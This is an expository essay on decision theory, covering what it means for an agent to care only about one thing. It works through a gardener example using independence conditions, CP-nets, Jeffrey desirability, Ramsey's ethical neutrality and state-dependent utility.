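A single weighing relation generates all four rankings. It puts {sweet, healthy} first, then {healthy}, then {sweet}, then the empty set.

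Two axioms characterise preferences of this kind:

1. If two options have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient but neither of two options has any of them, the agent's preference between those options stays the same.

Axiom 1 is the criterion from the start of this section, with Y as the set of salient properties an option has. Dietrich and List prove that an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if some weighing relation generates all her preference orders. The theorem requires that if two sets of properties are possible motivational states, their intersection is one too.

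The hard part is showing that two combinations of properties always compare the same way, even in different motivational states. Given two such states, we remove from each every property that the other lacks. The options compared in each state have none of the properties removed from that state, so by Axiom 2 the preferences between them don't change. Both comparisons now take place in the same motivational state, and the swapping argument used earlier for harvests shows that they must agree.

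Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, point out that the status of Axiom 1 depends on what "salient" means. If the salient properties are the only ones the agent distinguishes or pays attention to, the axiom is true almost by definition. The axiom is a real psychological hypothesis if "salient" instead means that she has properly grasped a property's significance. A policy maker, for example, might know that a policy leads to war without appreciating what war is like.

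Under Dietrich and List's theory, "she only cares about the harvest" can be true of the gardener on market days and false on Sundays, when she notices the river, even though she would weigh a harvest against a view the same way whenever she had both in mind. New information does not easily explain this pattern, because people do not normally learn a fact and forget it again every week. The theory also explains why a man fighting alcohol addiction might stay out of a bar, since he expects the tempting properties of wine to become salient inside and reverse his preference. Dietrich and List acknowledge that one could describe the same cases with fixed preferences over options *as the agent perceives them*, and they leave the choice between the two descriptions to psychologists.

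The stable weighing relation may be cyclic even when each preference order it generates is transitive. Suppose a buyer is choosing between a car that is fast and big, one that is fast and green, and one that is big and green. She might put speed above size when those two properties are salient, size above greenness when those are, and greenness above speed when those are. This cycle is possible only because so few kinds of car are available. If there were also cars with just one of the properties and a car with none, she would have to rank them all when all three properties were salient, and the cycle would disappear.

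### Can evidence count against the theory?

Dietrich and List argue that a theory can let the relevant properties change from one occasion to the next without being compatible with every choice. They say it makes predictions once we add hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which observable contexts produce them and how the agent weighs the properties. Together, these hypotheses determine the agent's preferences in every context.

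One such hypothesis can be enough for a test. If at most three properties are salient at a time, there are at most eight combinations of them, so a gardener who strictly ranks nine plots on one occasion refutes the hypothesis. If the same properties are salient in every context, her ranking should never change, as in standard theory. If each property counts in the same way whatever else is present (a weaker kind of independence than indifference), adding the same new property to two options should not reverse her preference between them.

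This answers the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, but all the testable content comes from the added hypotheses, much as it came from naming Y in the simpler criterion. These hypotheses are also easy to adjust after the fact. Dietrich and List consider a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, then switches when he starts thinking about whether dinner comes with Bordeaux. Neither place serves wine, so he seems to violate Axiom 2. They suggest that another property, the sophistication of the food, became salient at the same time. That may well be true, but a similar suggestion could rescue the axiom from any counterexample. It is a good defense of the axiom only if we have evidence, apart from his change of mind, that he had begun to care about sophisticated food.

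## Independence between attributes, and how it differs from indifference to one of them

A gardener who would give up exactly 5 kg of harvest for a river view cares about both the harvest and the view. Decision analysts might still call these two attributes (features of a plot) independent in her preferences, because the view is worth the same 5 kg to her on every plot. They use "independent" for several conditions that limit how far preferences about one attribute may depend on another, and she can meet all of them while caring about both attributes.

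Analysts want such conditions because they reduce the number of questions they have to ask. Plots with ten yes-or-no features come in 1,024 combinations, and without further assumptions an analyst needs a utility for each. If every feature contributes a fixed amount, twenty numbers are enough. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes working with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to weigh shortages against blood that expired. After checking that her preferences met one of the conditions, he could build her utility function from separate judgements about shortages and waste.

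### Three kinds of independence

*CUI Networks* (Engel and Wellman, 2008) follows the terminology of Keeney and Raiffa's standard 1976 textbook. Fertiliser is *preferentially independent* of the harvest if the gardener ranks fertiliser levels the same way whatever the size of the harvest. If she prefers 3 sacks to 1 when both plots yield 40 kg, she must also prefer 3 sacks to 1 when both yield 10 kg. Many everyday preferences have this all-else-equal form. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) quotes a man who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one, meaning a square one of similar height, wood and price.

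Fertiliser is *utility independent* of the harvest if the same holds for *lotteries*, which here are gambles over fertiliser levels with the harvest held fixed. This is harder to satisfy. One of Engel and Wellman's examples includes these utilities:

| | Top fitness | Good health | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Poor | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Better health is preferable in both rows, as preferential independence requires. But suppose the person must choose between good health for certain and a gamble with equal chances of top fitness and sickness. If she is rich, she prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 8.5, compared with 8 for good health. If she is poor, she is indifferent, since both options have an expected utility of 2. Health is therefore not utility independent of money.

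Fertiliser and harvest are *additively independent* if her preferences between lotteries over both depend only on how likely each fertiliser level is and how likely each harvest is. She must not care whether large harvests tend to come with a lot of fertiliser.

Each condition allows a different form of utility function. The first form follows from the definition, and the last two are in Bacchus and Grove (2013), *Graphical models for preference and utility*.

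| Condition | Utility of a state with fertiliser X and harvest Y |
|---|---|
| X is preferentially independent of Y | F(h(X), Y), where F rises with h(X) at every Y |
| X is utility independent of Y | f(Y) + g(Y)h(X), where g(Y) is positive |
| X and Y are additively independent | f(Y) + h(X) |

The function h gives each fertiliser level a score. Under utility independence, the harvest can change how valuable fertiliser is, through g, but not how she ranks gambles on it. Under additive independence, a given level of fertiliser contributes the same amount whatever the harvest. Each form is a special case of the one above it, so additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence.

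With three or more features, preferential independence can also lead to a sum of separate scores, if it holds for groups of features as well as single ones. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines someone choosing a flat by size, location and rent. At £500 a month she prefers 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² by the beach, but at £400 she prefers the beach flat. Her preference between combinations of size and location depends on the rent, even though she may always want more space, all else equal. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if no group of features shows this kind of dependence on the rest, some sum of separate scores reproduces her ranking. With only two features, an extra condition is needed. The sum need not reproduce her preferences between lotteries.

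### Health and wealth

Bacchus and Grove illustrate the difference between utility and additive independence with an agent who has these utilities:

| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

Health is utility independent of wealth, because the agent prefers the gamble with the better chance of health whether or not she is wealthy. Wealth is utility independent of health for the same reason. In the formula, g is 4 if she is wealthy and 2 if she is not, because health adds that much to her utility in each case.

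Additive independence fails. Suppose one lottery gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4, and another gives her an even chance of having both health and wealth or neither. The first is worth (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2 and the second (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Both lotteries give her a 50 per cent chance of health and a 50 per cent chance of wealth, so under additive independence she would be indifferent between them. She prefers the second because having both is worth more to her than the sum of what each is worth alone.

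Shoham (2013) points out in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* that additive independence holds if we change the 5 to a 3. Both lotteries are then worth 1.5, and her utility is the sum of 2 for health and 1 for wealth. The four states stay in the same order, so an observer could not detect the change from her choices between outcomes that are certain.

Keeney reports that if each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. With the original numbers, it is multiplicative. Her utility is (1 + 2*h*)(1 + *w*) − 1, where *h* is 1 if she has health and 0 if she does not, and *w* is defined the same way for wealth.

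With either set of numbers, the agent wants to be wealthy, so it would be wrong to say that she only cares about health. In the original version, wealth adds 3 to her utility if she is healthy and 1 if she is not. In Shoham's version, it always adds 1.

### A feature that never matters

If an agent only cared about health, the two cells in each row of the table would have the same utility, such as 5 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. *Expected Utility Networks* (La Mura and Shoham, 2013) calls a variable *payoff-irrelevant* if changing it while holding everything else fixed never changes utility. If the states record only fertiliser and harvest, and fertiliser is payoff-irrelevant, the gardener's utility function is just f(Y).

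This condition implies the other three. The function f(Y) can be written as f(Y) + h(X) with h = 0, so additive independence holds, and utility and preferential independence follow from it.

None of the three implies payoff-irrelevance, as Shoham's version of the example shows. Additive independence would still hold if wealth added 1,000 to the agent's utility and health only 2, although she would then care about almost nothing except wealth. The gardener who breaks ties in favour of fertiliser has preferential independence in both directions, because she ranks fertiliser levels the same way at every harvest and harvests the same way at every fertiliser level. But she fails the state-level criterion for caring only about the harvest.

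### Features that matter only some of the time

An agent's preferences about one feature can also depend on another. Boutilier and colleagues represent such preferences with a *CP-net* (conditional preference network), a diagram accompanied by a table of how the agent ranks each feature's values. An arrow runs from one feature to another if the first affects how the agent ranks values of the second. Each ranking applies when all else is equal.

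In their first example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so an arrow runs from soup to wine. Surprisingly, this is enough to rank all four dinners:

fish, white ≻ fish, red ≻ vegetable, red ≻ vegetable, white.

The middle comparison holds because both dinners come with red wine and she prefers fish soup. So she would rather have the wrong wine with her favourite soup than the right wine with the other one. Soup is preferentially independent of wine, but not vice versa. Engel and Wellman note that preferential and utility independence coincide for two-valued features, so utility independence can also hold in only one direction.

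Now suppose the gardener always prefers a large harvest to a small one. A small harvest bothers her less if she knows that she looked after the bed, so in that case she prefers more fertiliser to less. If the harvest is large, she does not care how much fertiliser she used. The CP-net has an arrow from harvest to fertiliser, and her ranking is

large, more ∼ large, less ≻ small, more ≻ small, less.

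A gardener who cares about fertiliser only when the harvest is small fails preferential independence, because her ranking of fertiliser levels changes with the harvest. A gardener who wants more fertiliser whatever the harvest passes, even though she cares about fertiliser more often. So we can't treat independence as a rough measure of not caring.

Independence can also be conditional on a third feature. Fertiliser and harvest are *conditionally additively independent* given the view if they are additively independent both among plots with a view and among plots without one. Bacchus and Grove give the corresponding utility function as f(X, V) + g(Y, V), where V is the view. This would fit a gardener who likes to see a well-fertilised bed only on a plot without a river view, because on a plot with one she spends her time looking at the water.

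Indifference leaves less freedom than one might expect. Suppose a gardener tells us that fertiliser never matters to her, all else equal, but that she wants a large harvest if she used a lot of fertiliser and a small one if she used little. Then

more, large ≻ more, small ∼ less, small ≻ less, large ∼ more, large,

and the first state is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that if someone's preference about one feature reverses with another, she can't be indifferent to the other, all else equal.

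Perhaps this gardener wants fertiliser and harvest to match. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013) represents a preference for matching with a CP-net that has arrows in both directions. The two matching states are then the best. If she counts them as equally good, and the two mismatched states as equally bad, she does care about only one thing, whether the features match, yet neither fertiliser nor harvest is preferentially independent of the other.

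*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests taking such failures as a sign that we have described the agent's basic desires in terms of the wrong features. That seems sensible for this gardener, but it would not help us find out whether someone with independent preferences cares about one feature or several.

### Given a fact, or given a taste

Keeney and Raiffa compared the role of utility independence to that of probabilistic independence. Shoham thinks the comparison is misleading, because "conditional utility" can mean two things. We can ask how much John would value beef as a main course given that the starter is salmon mousse, or given that he is a vegetarian. The first question conditions on a fact about the world, and the second on a fact about John's tastes. The standard definitions concern the first kind of fact. For the gardener, the corresponding questions are how much she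 would value another sack of fertiliser given that the harvest came to 40 kg, and given that she only cares about the harvest.

To make the second reading precise, Shoham describes a person's tastes as a set of all-or-nothing *factors*. Each factor has a weight of at least zero, the weights add up to 1, and the utility of a state is the total weight of the factors present in it. If x and y are sets of factors, then

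u(x | y) = u(x ∩ y) / u(y)

is the utility of x given that all of the person's utility comes from y. In his example, someone gets 0.7 of his utility from a Ford, 0.2 from a Maserati and 0.1 from a Rolls-Royce. If we learn that he takes no pleasure in British cars, the Rolls-Royce drops out and the Ford's share rises to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

In this sense, x is independent of y if u(x | y) = u(x). Suppose the man also wants a Toyota, and the weights are 1/3 each for the Ford and the Rolls-Royce and 1/6 each for the Maserati and the Toyota. Cars from English-speaking countries then account for two-thirds of his utility. If we learn that he only cares about European cars, cars from English-speaking countries still account for two-thirds, so being from an English-speaking country is independent of being European.

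Because the weights behave exactly like probabilities, Shoham can reuse the theory of Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, usually with arrows from causes to effects. In a *utility network*, arrows run from a desire to the things a person wants because of it. For example, a man's love of a certain motorcycle leads him to want to buy it, which leads him to want money. Given that he wants to buy it, the value he places on money is independent of his love of the motorcycle.

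This resembles the commenter's idea that one thing can screen off another, except that it concerns desires rather than choices. A network in which the only arrow into "fertiliser" came from "harvest" would represent the claim that the gardener wants fertiliser only for the harvest, but we would still need a way to check that claim. Shoham also did not know whether the factors would be intuitive. He could rewrite any utility function in terms of factors, but might need about as many factors as states.

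### Borrowing the rules of probability

Probabilistic independence satisfies a few general rules. One is symmetry, meaning that if A is independent of B, then B is independent of A. Another is that if A is independent of B and D together, it is independent of each of them. We can use such rules to derive new independence claims from old ones without checking the numbers. Standard utility independence violates the symmetry rule, as we saw with the soup and wine. Shoham's version satisfies all the rules because it has the same mathematics as probability.

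Some definitions that condition on facts about the world also work well. Bacchus and Grove prove that any utility function has a network in which two sets of features are conditionally additively independent given the rest exactly when no line directly joins them. Brafman and Engel (2010), in *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences*, define a conditional utility that obeys additive versions of the chain rule and Bayes' rule. The resulting independence has the same properties as probabilistic independence, so they can reuse algorithms such as belief propagation, which computes probabilities in a network.

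La Mura and Shoham compare utilities by their ratios instead. Health and wealth are independent in their sense if health multiplies the agent's utility by the same factor whether or not she is wealthy. They consider two sets of utilities, listed here in the order both, health only, wealth only, neither:

| Utilities | Effect of health if wealthy | Effect of health if not wealthy | Independent by ratios? | Additively independent? |
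|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | × 3 | × 3 | yes | no |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | × 2 | × 3 | no | yes |

These are the two sets of utilities from the earlier example with 1 added to each number. Adding a constant changes none of the agent's preferences between lotteries, but it changes the ratios. If we add another 1 to the first row, we get 7, 4, 3 and 2, and the independence disappears. La Mura and Shoham's condition therefore depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale, and the agent's preferences between lotteries don't determine where that is. Payoff-irrelevance doesn't depend on the zero, because equal utilities stay equal when we add the same number to both.

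La Mura and Shoham's definition gives a way to divide up decisions. They prove that if two groups of variables are independent in both probability and utility, their expected utilities separate too. If the gardener's vegetable plot and her pond were independent in this way, two helpers could each manage one without consulting the other, and do as well as a single person managing both.

### Stating that only the harvest matters

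A symmetric condition, though useful for calculation, cannot state that the gardener cares about the harvest and not the fertiliser, because swapping the two changes that claim but leaves the condition the same. Additive independence, La Mura and Shoham's ratio condition and Brafman and Engel's version therefore cannot state the claim directly. The commenter's equation avoids this problem because it relates fertiliser to a third variable, the gardener's choice. Preferential and utility independence need not be symmetric, but they hold in the health and wealth example even though both features matter.

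Shoham's version can express the claim indirectly. If Y is now the set of factors that concern the harvest, the claim is that u(Y) = 1. Since u(Y | Y) is always 1, this amounts to saying that Y is independent of itself. (Similarly, an event with positive probability is independent of itself only if it is certain.) This approach works only if we have already described her tastes in terms of suitable factors.

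A simpler criterion requires that the harvest be payoff-relevant and that everything else be payoff-irrelevant, even in combination. This restates the state-level criterion in terms of utilities. She may still have a reason to want fertiliser. La Mura and Shoham call a payoff-irrelevant variable purely instrumental if choosing its value affects the probability of something that matters, and whether she sees fertiliser that way depends on her beliefs.

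## Preferences under uncertainty: wanting X as a sign of Y

A world state specifies the harvest, but the gardener has to decide in April what to do with a plot, months before she knows what it will yield. Each decision gives her a lottery over world states, so the claim that she cares only about the harvest has to cover her preferences over lotteries too.

For an agent that maximises expected utility, the criterion is that two lotteries are tied whenever they give each size of harvest the same probability. This is equivalent to the state-level criterion. If her utility function has the form f(Y), the expected utility of a lottery is

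Σ P(Y = y) f(y), added up over all harvests y,

which depends only on the harvest probabilities. Conversely, a state counts as a lottery that gives that state probability 1, so if lotteries with the same harvest probabilities are tied, states with the same harvest are tied too. Additive independence was weaker, because it only tied lotteries that also gave each fertiliser level the same probability.

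Matching the average harvest of two lotteries is not enough, because the gardener with the small cellar prefers a certain 40 kg to an even chance of 20 kg or 60 kg.

The equivalence can fail for agents that do not maximise expected utility. A gardener might be indifferent between any two states with the same harvest, but hate not knowing what is in her soil. She passes the test for states, but fails the test for lotteries because she prefers a 40 kg harvest with 2 sacks of fertiliser to a 40 kg harvest with a coin toss between 1 sack and 3. An expected-utility maximiser who was indifferent between those states could not have this preference, because the coin toss would have the same expected utility as the certain 2 sacks.

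### How welcome the news would be

Outside experiments, people rarely face lotteries with stated probabilities. The gardener is more likely to compare two propositions, "I use fertiliser this year" and "I use none", and to supply the probabilities herself. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory around such comparisons in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, the *desirability* of a proposition A is the agent's expected utility given that A is true:

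des(A) = Σ P(w | A) u(w), added up over all states w.

We can think of it as how welcome the news that A is true would be.

Suppose a good harvest has utility 1 and a poor one 0, and the gardener expects a good harvest with probability 0.8 if she uses fertiliser and 0.3 if she does not. The table compares a gardener who cares only about the harvest with one who also dislikes fertiliser and loses 0.5 utility if she uses it.

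| | Chance of a good harvest | Desirability if she cares only about the harvest | Desirability if she also dislikes fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| No fertiliser | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The gardener who cares only about the harvest has a clear preference about fertiliser, while the one who dislikes fertiliser is indifferent. So whether an agent has a preference about X does not show whether she cares about X for its own sake.

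If her utility is a sum f(Y) + h(X), the desirability of using x sacks is

des(X = x) = E[f(Y) | X = x] + h(x).

The first term is what x leads her to expect from the harvest, and the second is how she feels about x itself. Her ranking of fertiliser levels depends only on their sum. The harvest term favours fertiliser by 0.5, so a gardener with a milder dislike would still choose it. If her dislike subtracted only 0.2, for example, the desirability would be 0.6 with fertiliser and 0.3 without it.

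Her dislike of fertiliser also affects how she feels about news of the harvest. Suppose a neighbour is looking after the plot and she thinks he is as likely to use fertiliser as not. News of a good harvest would raise her probability that he used fertiliser from 0.5 to about 0.73, so the desirability of that news is only about 0.64 for the gardener with the stronger dislike.

Desirability does not distinguish signs from causes, so the numbers would be the same if fertiliser had no effect and was only a sign of good soil.

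We could try to tell the two gardeners apart by asking about more specific propositions. "Fertiliser and a good harvest" has desirability 1 for the gardener who cares only about the harvest and 0.5 for the one who dislikes fertiliser, while "no fertiliser and a good harvest" has desirability 1 for both. However, as with the choice-probability test, this works only if the propositions also settle everything else that matters to the gardener, such as the river view.

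### Propositions that do not matter in themselves

Frank Ramsey faced a related problem in "Truth and Probability", published in 1931, after his death, when he tried to measure how strongly people believe things from their preferences between gambles. Elliott (2017) reconstructs his method in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*.

The first task is to find a proposition that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose we offer the gardener a watering can if the summer is dry and a packet of seeds if it is wet, or the same prizes the other way round. She prefers the can to the seeds, yet she is indifferent between the gambles. If a and b are the utilities of the can and the seeds, and z is her probability for a dry summer, then

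za + (1 − z)b = zb + (1 − z)a.

Since a and b differ, z has to be 1/2.

But a watering can is more useful in a dry summer. Say its utility is 4 if the summer is dry and 2 if it is wet, while the seeds have utility 1 either way. If she thinks a dry summer has probability 1/4, each gamble has an expected utility of 1.75. She is indifferent, and we would wrongly conclude that she considers a dry summer as likely as a wet one.

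Ramsey's solution was to bet only on propositions that the person doesn't care about, which he called *ethically neutral*, although they have nothing in particular to do with ethics. In Elliott's notation, P is ethically neutral if

w ∼ (w and P) ∼ (w and not P)

for every outcome w that leaves P open. The way a coin lands is the usual example. (Ramsey's test for probability 1/2 can get by with less. If she disliked dry summers equally whatever her prize, the dislike would affect both gambles equally and cancel out.)

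*Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride, Marion and colleagues, 2023) shows how an ethically neutral proposition with probability 1/2 lets us compare differences in utility. If the gardener is indifferent between "60 kg if heads, 10 kg if tails" and "40 kg if heads, 30 kg if tails", then u(60) + u(10) = u(40) + u(30). Going from 40 kg to 60 kg is therefore worth as much to her as going from 10 kg to 30 kg. Ramsey used such comparisons to construct a utility scale, from which he worked out her other beliefs.

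Ethical neutrality gives the right answer for both gardeners in the table. The gardener who cares only about the harvest doesn't mind whether she used fertiliser if the harvest and everything else stay the same. Fertiliser is therefore ethically neutral for her, even though she would welcome the news that she had used it. It is not ethically neutral for the gardener who dislikes fertiliser, even though she is indifferent to the news.

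### What it means to hold everything else fixed

It is hard to define "everything else". Ramsey relied on *logical atomism*, the doctrine that a set of basic propositions settles everything about a world, and that each can be true or false independently of the others. He called a basic proposition ethically neutral for a person who is indifferent between any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true. Howard Sobel objected that hardly anything is neutral by this definition. He did not care whether the politician Dan Quayle had an even number of hairs on his head, but he would care in a world where he had bet on it. Elliott replies that any bets must also have the same payouts in both worlds. He thinks the real problem is that most philosophers now reject logical atomism, and without it we can't assume that two worlds could differ in just one proposition.

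We make a similar assumption on a small scale in our model of the gardener, where fertiliser, harvest and view can vary independently. The model would not work if Y were the weight of the harvest from a plot of fixed size and X were the weight per square metre, because neither could change without the other.

Richard Bradley's definition avoids atomism. It counts P as ethically neutral if (P and Q) ∼ Q ∼ (not P and Q) for *every* proposition Q that is compatible with both P and its negation. Elliott shows that even a coin toss fails this test. Let P be "the coin lands heads", and let Q be "the coin lands heads and I get $100,000, or it does not and I get kicked in the shins". "P and Q" means heads and the money, while "not P and Q" means tails and the kick. We can construct such a Q for any proposition that could be true or false, so nothing of interest is ethically neutral for anyone with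 remotely normal preferences. Even for the gardener who cares only about her harvest, fertiliser fails the test when Q is "fertiliser and 60 kg, or no fertiliser and 5 kg".

The obvious fix is to consider only highly specific outcomes, which excludes these Qs because they don't specify the prize. Elliott accepts that this blocks the counterexample, but he sees little reason to assume that everyone has an ethically neutral proposition of the kind Ramsey needs. Rationality does not require people to have one, and Ramsey's method cannot start without one.

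Elliott's alternative is to use different outcomes that the person values equally, so that it no longer matters whether she cares about P. Suppose a gardener dislikes fertiliser so much that 45 kg with it is only as good as 40 kg without it, and 25 kg with it is only as good as 20 kg without it. She doesn't know whether her plot has fertiliser, and we offer her two gambles:

| | If the plot has fertiliser | If it has none |
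|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 45 kg | 20 kg |
| Gamble 2 | 25 kg | 40 kg |

Each gamble gives her the better of two values in one case and the worse in the other. If she is indifferent between the gambles, she must consider both cases equally likely, so we have measured her belief despite her dislike of fertiliser.

Elliott proves that this is enough to construct a utility scale, provided there are enough equally good outcomes. For any two outcomes, there must be a proposition with probability 1/2, an outcome as good as one of them in which the proposition is true, and an outcome as good as the other in which it is false. He admits that this is a fairly strong assumption. For the gardener who uses fertiliser only to break ties, a proposition about fertiliser may not work, because no state with fertiliser is exactly as good for her as one without it, so we would have to find another proposition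 to bet on.

### Averaging out what the agent never sees

People often care about things they will never find out. Someone who pays to have her name etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system would presumably be upset to learn that the engraver had left it off, though she may never find out. *The Pointers Problem*, a forum post about how an AI system could learn what people want, discusses such cases. In one example, an AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. If she ranks a world low when she notices mass graves in the pictures, the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

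A reply below the post argues that behaviour alone cannot distinguish preferences about hidden variables from preferences about what the agent observes and does. Suppose an agent's utility u depends on her observations o, her actions a and some hidden variables H. Define a new utility function by averaging over H:

u′(o, a) = E[u(o, a, H) | o, a].

An agent makes the same choices whether it maximises the expected value of u′ or of u. This is because the expected utility of an action is an average over everything the agent is uncertain about, and averaging over the hidden variables first gives the same result as averaging over them last.

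For example, suppose the gardener who dislikes fertiliser, with a disutility of 0.5, leaves the country every summer and never learns how the harvest turned out. Before she goes, she sees whether the soil is dark or pale and decides whether to fertilise it.

| | Chance of a good harvest with fertiliser | Chance without | Utility of fertilising (u′) | Utility of not fertilising (u′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
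| Dark soil | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pale soil | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If half of all plots have dark soil, the average chance of a good harvest is still 0.8 with fertiliser and 0.3 without, so a gardener who could not see the soil would be indifferent. The gardener in this example can see it, so she fertilises only pale soil.

Another person might have no interest in harvests and just enjoy spreading fertiliser on pale soil and leaving dark soil alone. Her utilities are in the last two columns. She makes the same choices, but she wants entirely different things for their own sake.

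A utility function can depend on the environment, the agent's internal state, its observations, its actions, or several of these at once. A gardener, for example, might want the plot to yield well, to feel confident that it will, to see a full basket, or to dig. Averaging over possible environments converts a preference about the environment into one about observations and actions, but behaviour can still rule out some possibilities. If the gardener cared only about her own actions, and preferred one of them, she would treat dark and pale soil the same way.

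The construction works only for fixed beliefs, because the probabilities in the table are built into u′. Suppose the gardener who wants a harvest learns that fertiliser does nothing on pale soil. Her chance of a good harvest from fertilising it drops from 0.7 to 0.1, and the utility of fertilising it drops to −0.4, so she stops. The gardener who enjoys spreading fertiliser on pale soil carries on, so experimentally changing an agent's beliefs can help distinguish the two.

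We can get round this if a leaflet about fertiliser counts as one of the gardener's observations, because u′ can then depend on whether she has read it. A gardener with this u′ would lose enthusiasm for fertilising pale soil on reading the leaflet, by exactly as much as someone who wanted a harvest would. So only her initial beliefs have to stay fixed, including how she would respond to any evidence. But this u′ is rather contrived, since it needs a separate taste for every leaflet she might read.

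A review posted below *The Pointers Problem* points out that people keep learning, so we should treat a person's model of the world as a starting point that evidence can revise. Her utility function then has to make sense under every hypothesis she might come to accept. This seems to favour a utility function that depends on the harvest, because f stays the same whatever she comes to believe about gardening, while we have to recalculate u′ for every set of starting beliefs.

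Some preferences do not affect the gardener's behaviour under any beliefs she is likely to hold. If she hopes that her great-grandmother was happy, this adds the same amount to the expected utility of everything she could do, so it never influences her choices. *The Pointers Problem* makes the same point about the happiness of people one will never affect. So even a complete record of the gardener's choices could not establish that she cares *only* about the harvest, but at most that she cares about nothing else she can influence.

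### Different beliefs and tastes, same choices

Even when the agent finds out what happened, her choices may not reveal how much they depend on her beliefs and how much on her tastes. Suppose two gardeners, Ann and Beth, each take over a plot in winter without knowing whether the previous tenant fertilised it. They can't change that, but they can choose a crop. Potatoes yield 30 kg if the plot was fertilised and 10 kg if it wasn't. Beans yield 20 kg either way.

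| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the plot has fertiliser | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Utility of each kilogram if it has fertiliser | 1 | 1.6 |
| Utility of each kilogram if it has none | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of potatoes | 26 | 26 |
| Expected utility of beans | 20 | 20 |

Ann cares only about the harvest. Beth values a kilogram four times as much if it grew in a well-fertilised bed, so she fails the state-level criterion. Yet they agree about potatoes and beans, and would agree about any other crops, because probability times value per kilogram is the same for both of them whether the bed is well fertilised (0.8 × 1 = 0.5 × 1.6) or not (0.2 × 1 = 0.5 × 0.4).

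Economists call Beth's utility *state-dependent* because the value of a result depends on which state she is in. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that we can always construct such a rival description. If we replace the agent's probabilities p(s) with any other nonzero probabilities q(s), and multiply her utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s), every expected utility stays the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane drew attention to the problem in 1990.

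This was a problem for the standard theory, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage listed conditions under which a person's choices fit one set of probabilities and one utility function that doesn't depend on the state. Many people took this to mean that choices reveal beliefs. Beth's choices satisfy his conditions too, since she prefers more kilograms to fewer whether or not the plot has fertiliser. In the previous section's terms, the harvest is utility independent of fertiliser for her, and Savage's conditions require nothing stronger. Baccelli reports that the economist Edi Karni regards the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state as a convention with no consequences for choice. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) gives conditions for a version of Savage's theory in which utility may depend on events and the probabilities are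 not unique.

In another of Baccelli's examples, a trader thinks that next month a euro is equally likely to be worth one dollar or two, and she cares only about her wealth in dollars. If she bets in dollars, she treats the two possibilities equally, but if she bets in euros, she values a prize twice as much when the euro is worth two dollars. An observer who assumed that a euro was worth the same to her in either case would conclude from her euro bets that she gave the higher exchange rate a probability of 2/3. The probability we attribute to her therefore depends on the currency we use for the bets.

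*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that two descriptions of a person can imply the same preferences and still differ psychologically, so not all such descriptions are equivalent. Ann and Beth therefore seem to be more than one person described in two ways, since Ann would tell us that the plot probably has fertiliser and Beth would call it a toss-up.

Ethically neutral propositions do not help if choices are our only evidence. Suppose a person doesn't mind which of two prizes she gets if an event happens, as long as she gets the other if it doesn't. She may give the event probability 1/2 and value each prize the same whether or not it happens. But she would be just as indifferent if she gave the event probability 1/3 and multiplied the value of the prizes by 1.5 if it happens and 0.75 if it doesn't. Calling the event ethically neutral assumes that it doesn't affect how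 much she values the prizes, which, as Baccelli points out, is what we wanted to establish.

### When choices can separate beliefs from tastes

Ann's choices would tell us more if she could influence whether the plot has fertiliser. Suppose the site manager fertilises plots in spring, and does so with probability 0.8 if she asks him to and 0.3 if she doesn't. Asking costs her nothing, so she asks only if her crop would benefit. Now consider a rival description of Ann that multiplies the value of a kilogram by g if the plot has fertiliser and by k if it does not. For the crops where she asks, its probabilities have to be 0.8/g and 0.2/k, and for the others they have to be 0.3/g and 0.7/k. Probabilities add up to 1, so

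0.8/g + 0.2/k = 1 and 0.3/g + 0.7/k = 1.

Many values of g and k satisfy the first equation, including Beth's 1.6 and 0.4, but only g = 1 and k = 1 satisfy both. Ann's choices therefore now rule out any description on which the same harvest is worth more with fertiliser than without. Baccelli proves a general version for any number of states, provided the agent's influence produces enough different sets of probabilities. The proof assumes that exerting this influence is equally burdensome whatever she chooses. It also assumes that any taste for fertiliser is the same for every crop. If Beth might like fertilised potatoes more than fertilised beans, the problem returns.

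Jacques Drèze and others held that beliefs can be separated from tastes only with such influence. Baccelli disagrees, because some agents use different probabilities for different options without having any influence. A cautious gardener, for example, might think that the probability of fertiliser could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and judge each crop by its worst case. For potatoes the worst case is 0.3, which gives an expected harvest of 16 kg. For carrots that yield 10 kg with fertiliser and 30 kg without, it is 0.8, which gives 14 kg. She therefore uses the same two sets of probabilities as Ann did with the manager's help, and the same two equations rule out rival descriptions. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen also finds that choices often determine both utilities and beliefs once we give up expected utility.

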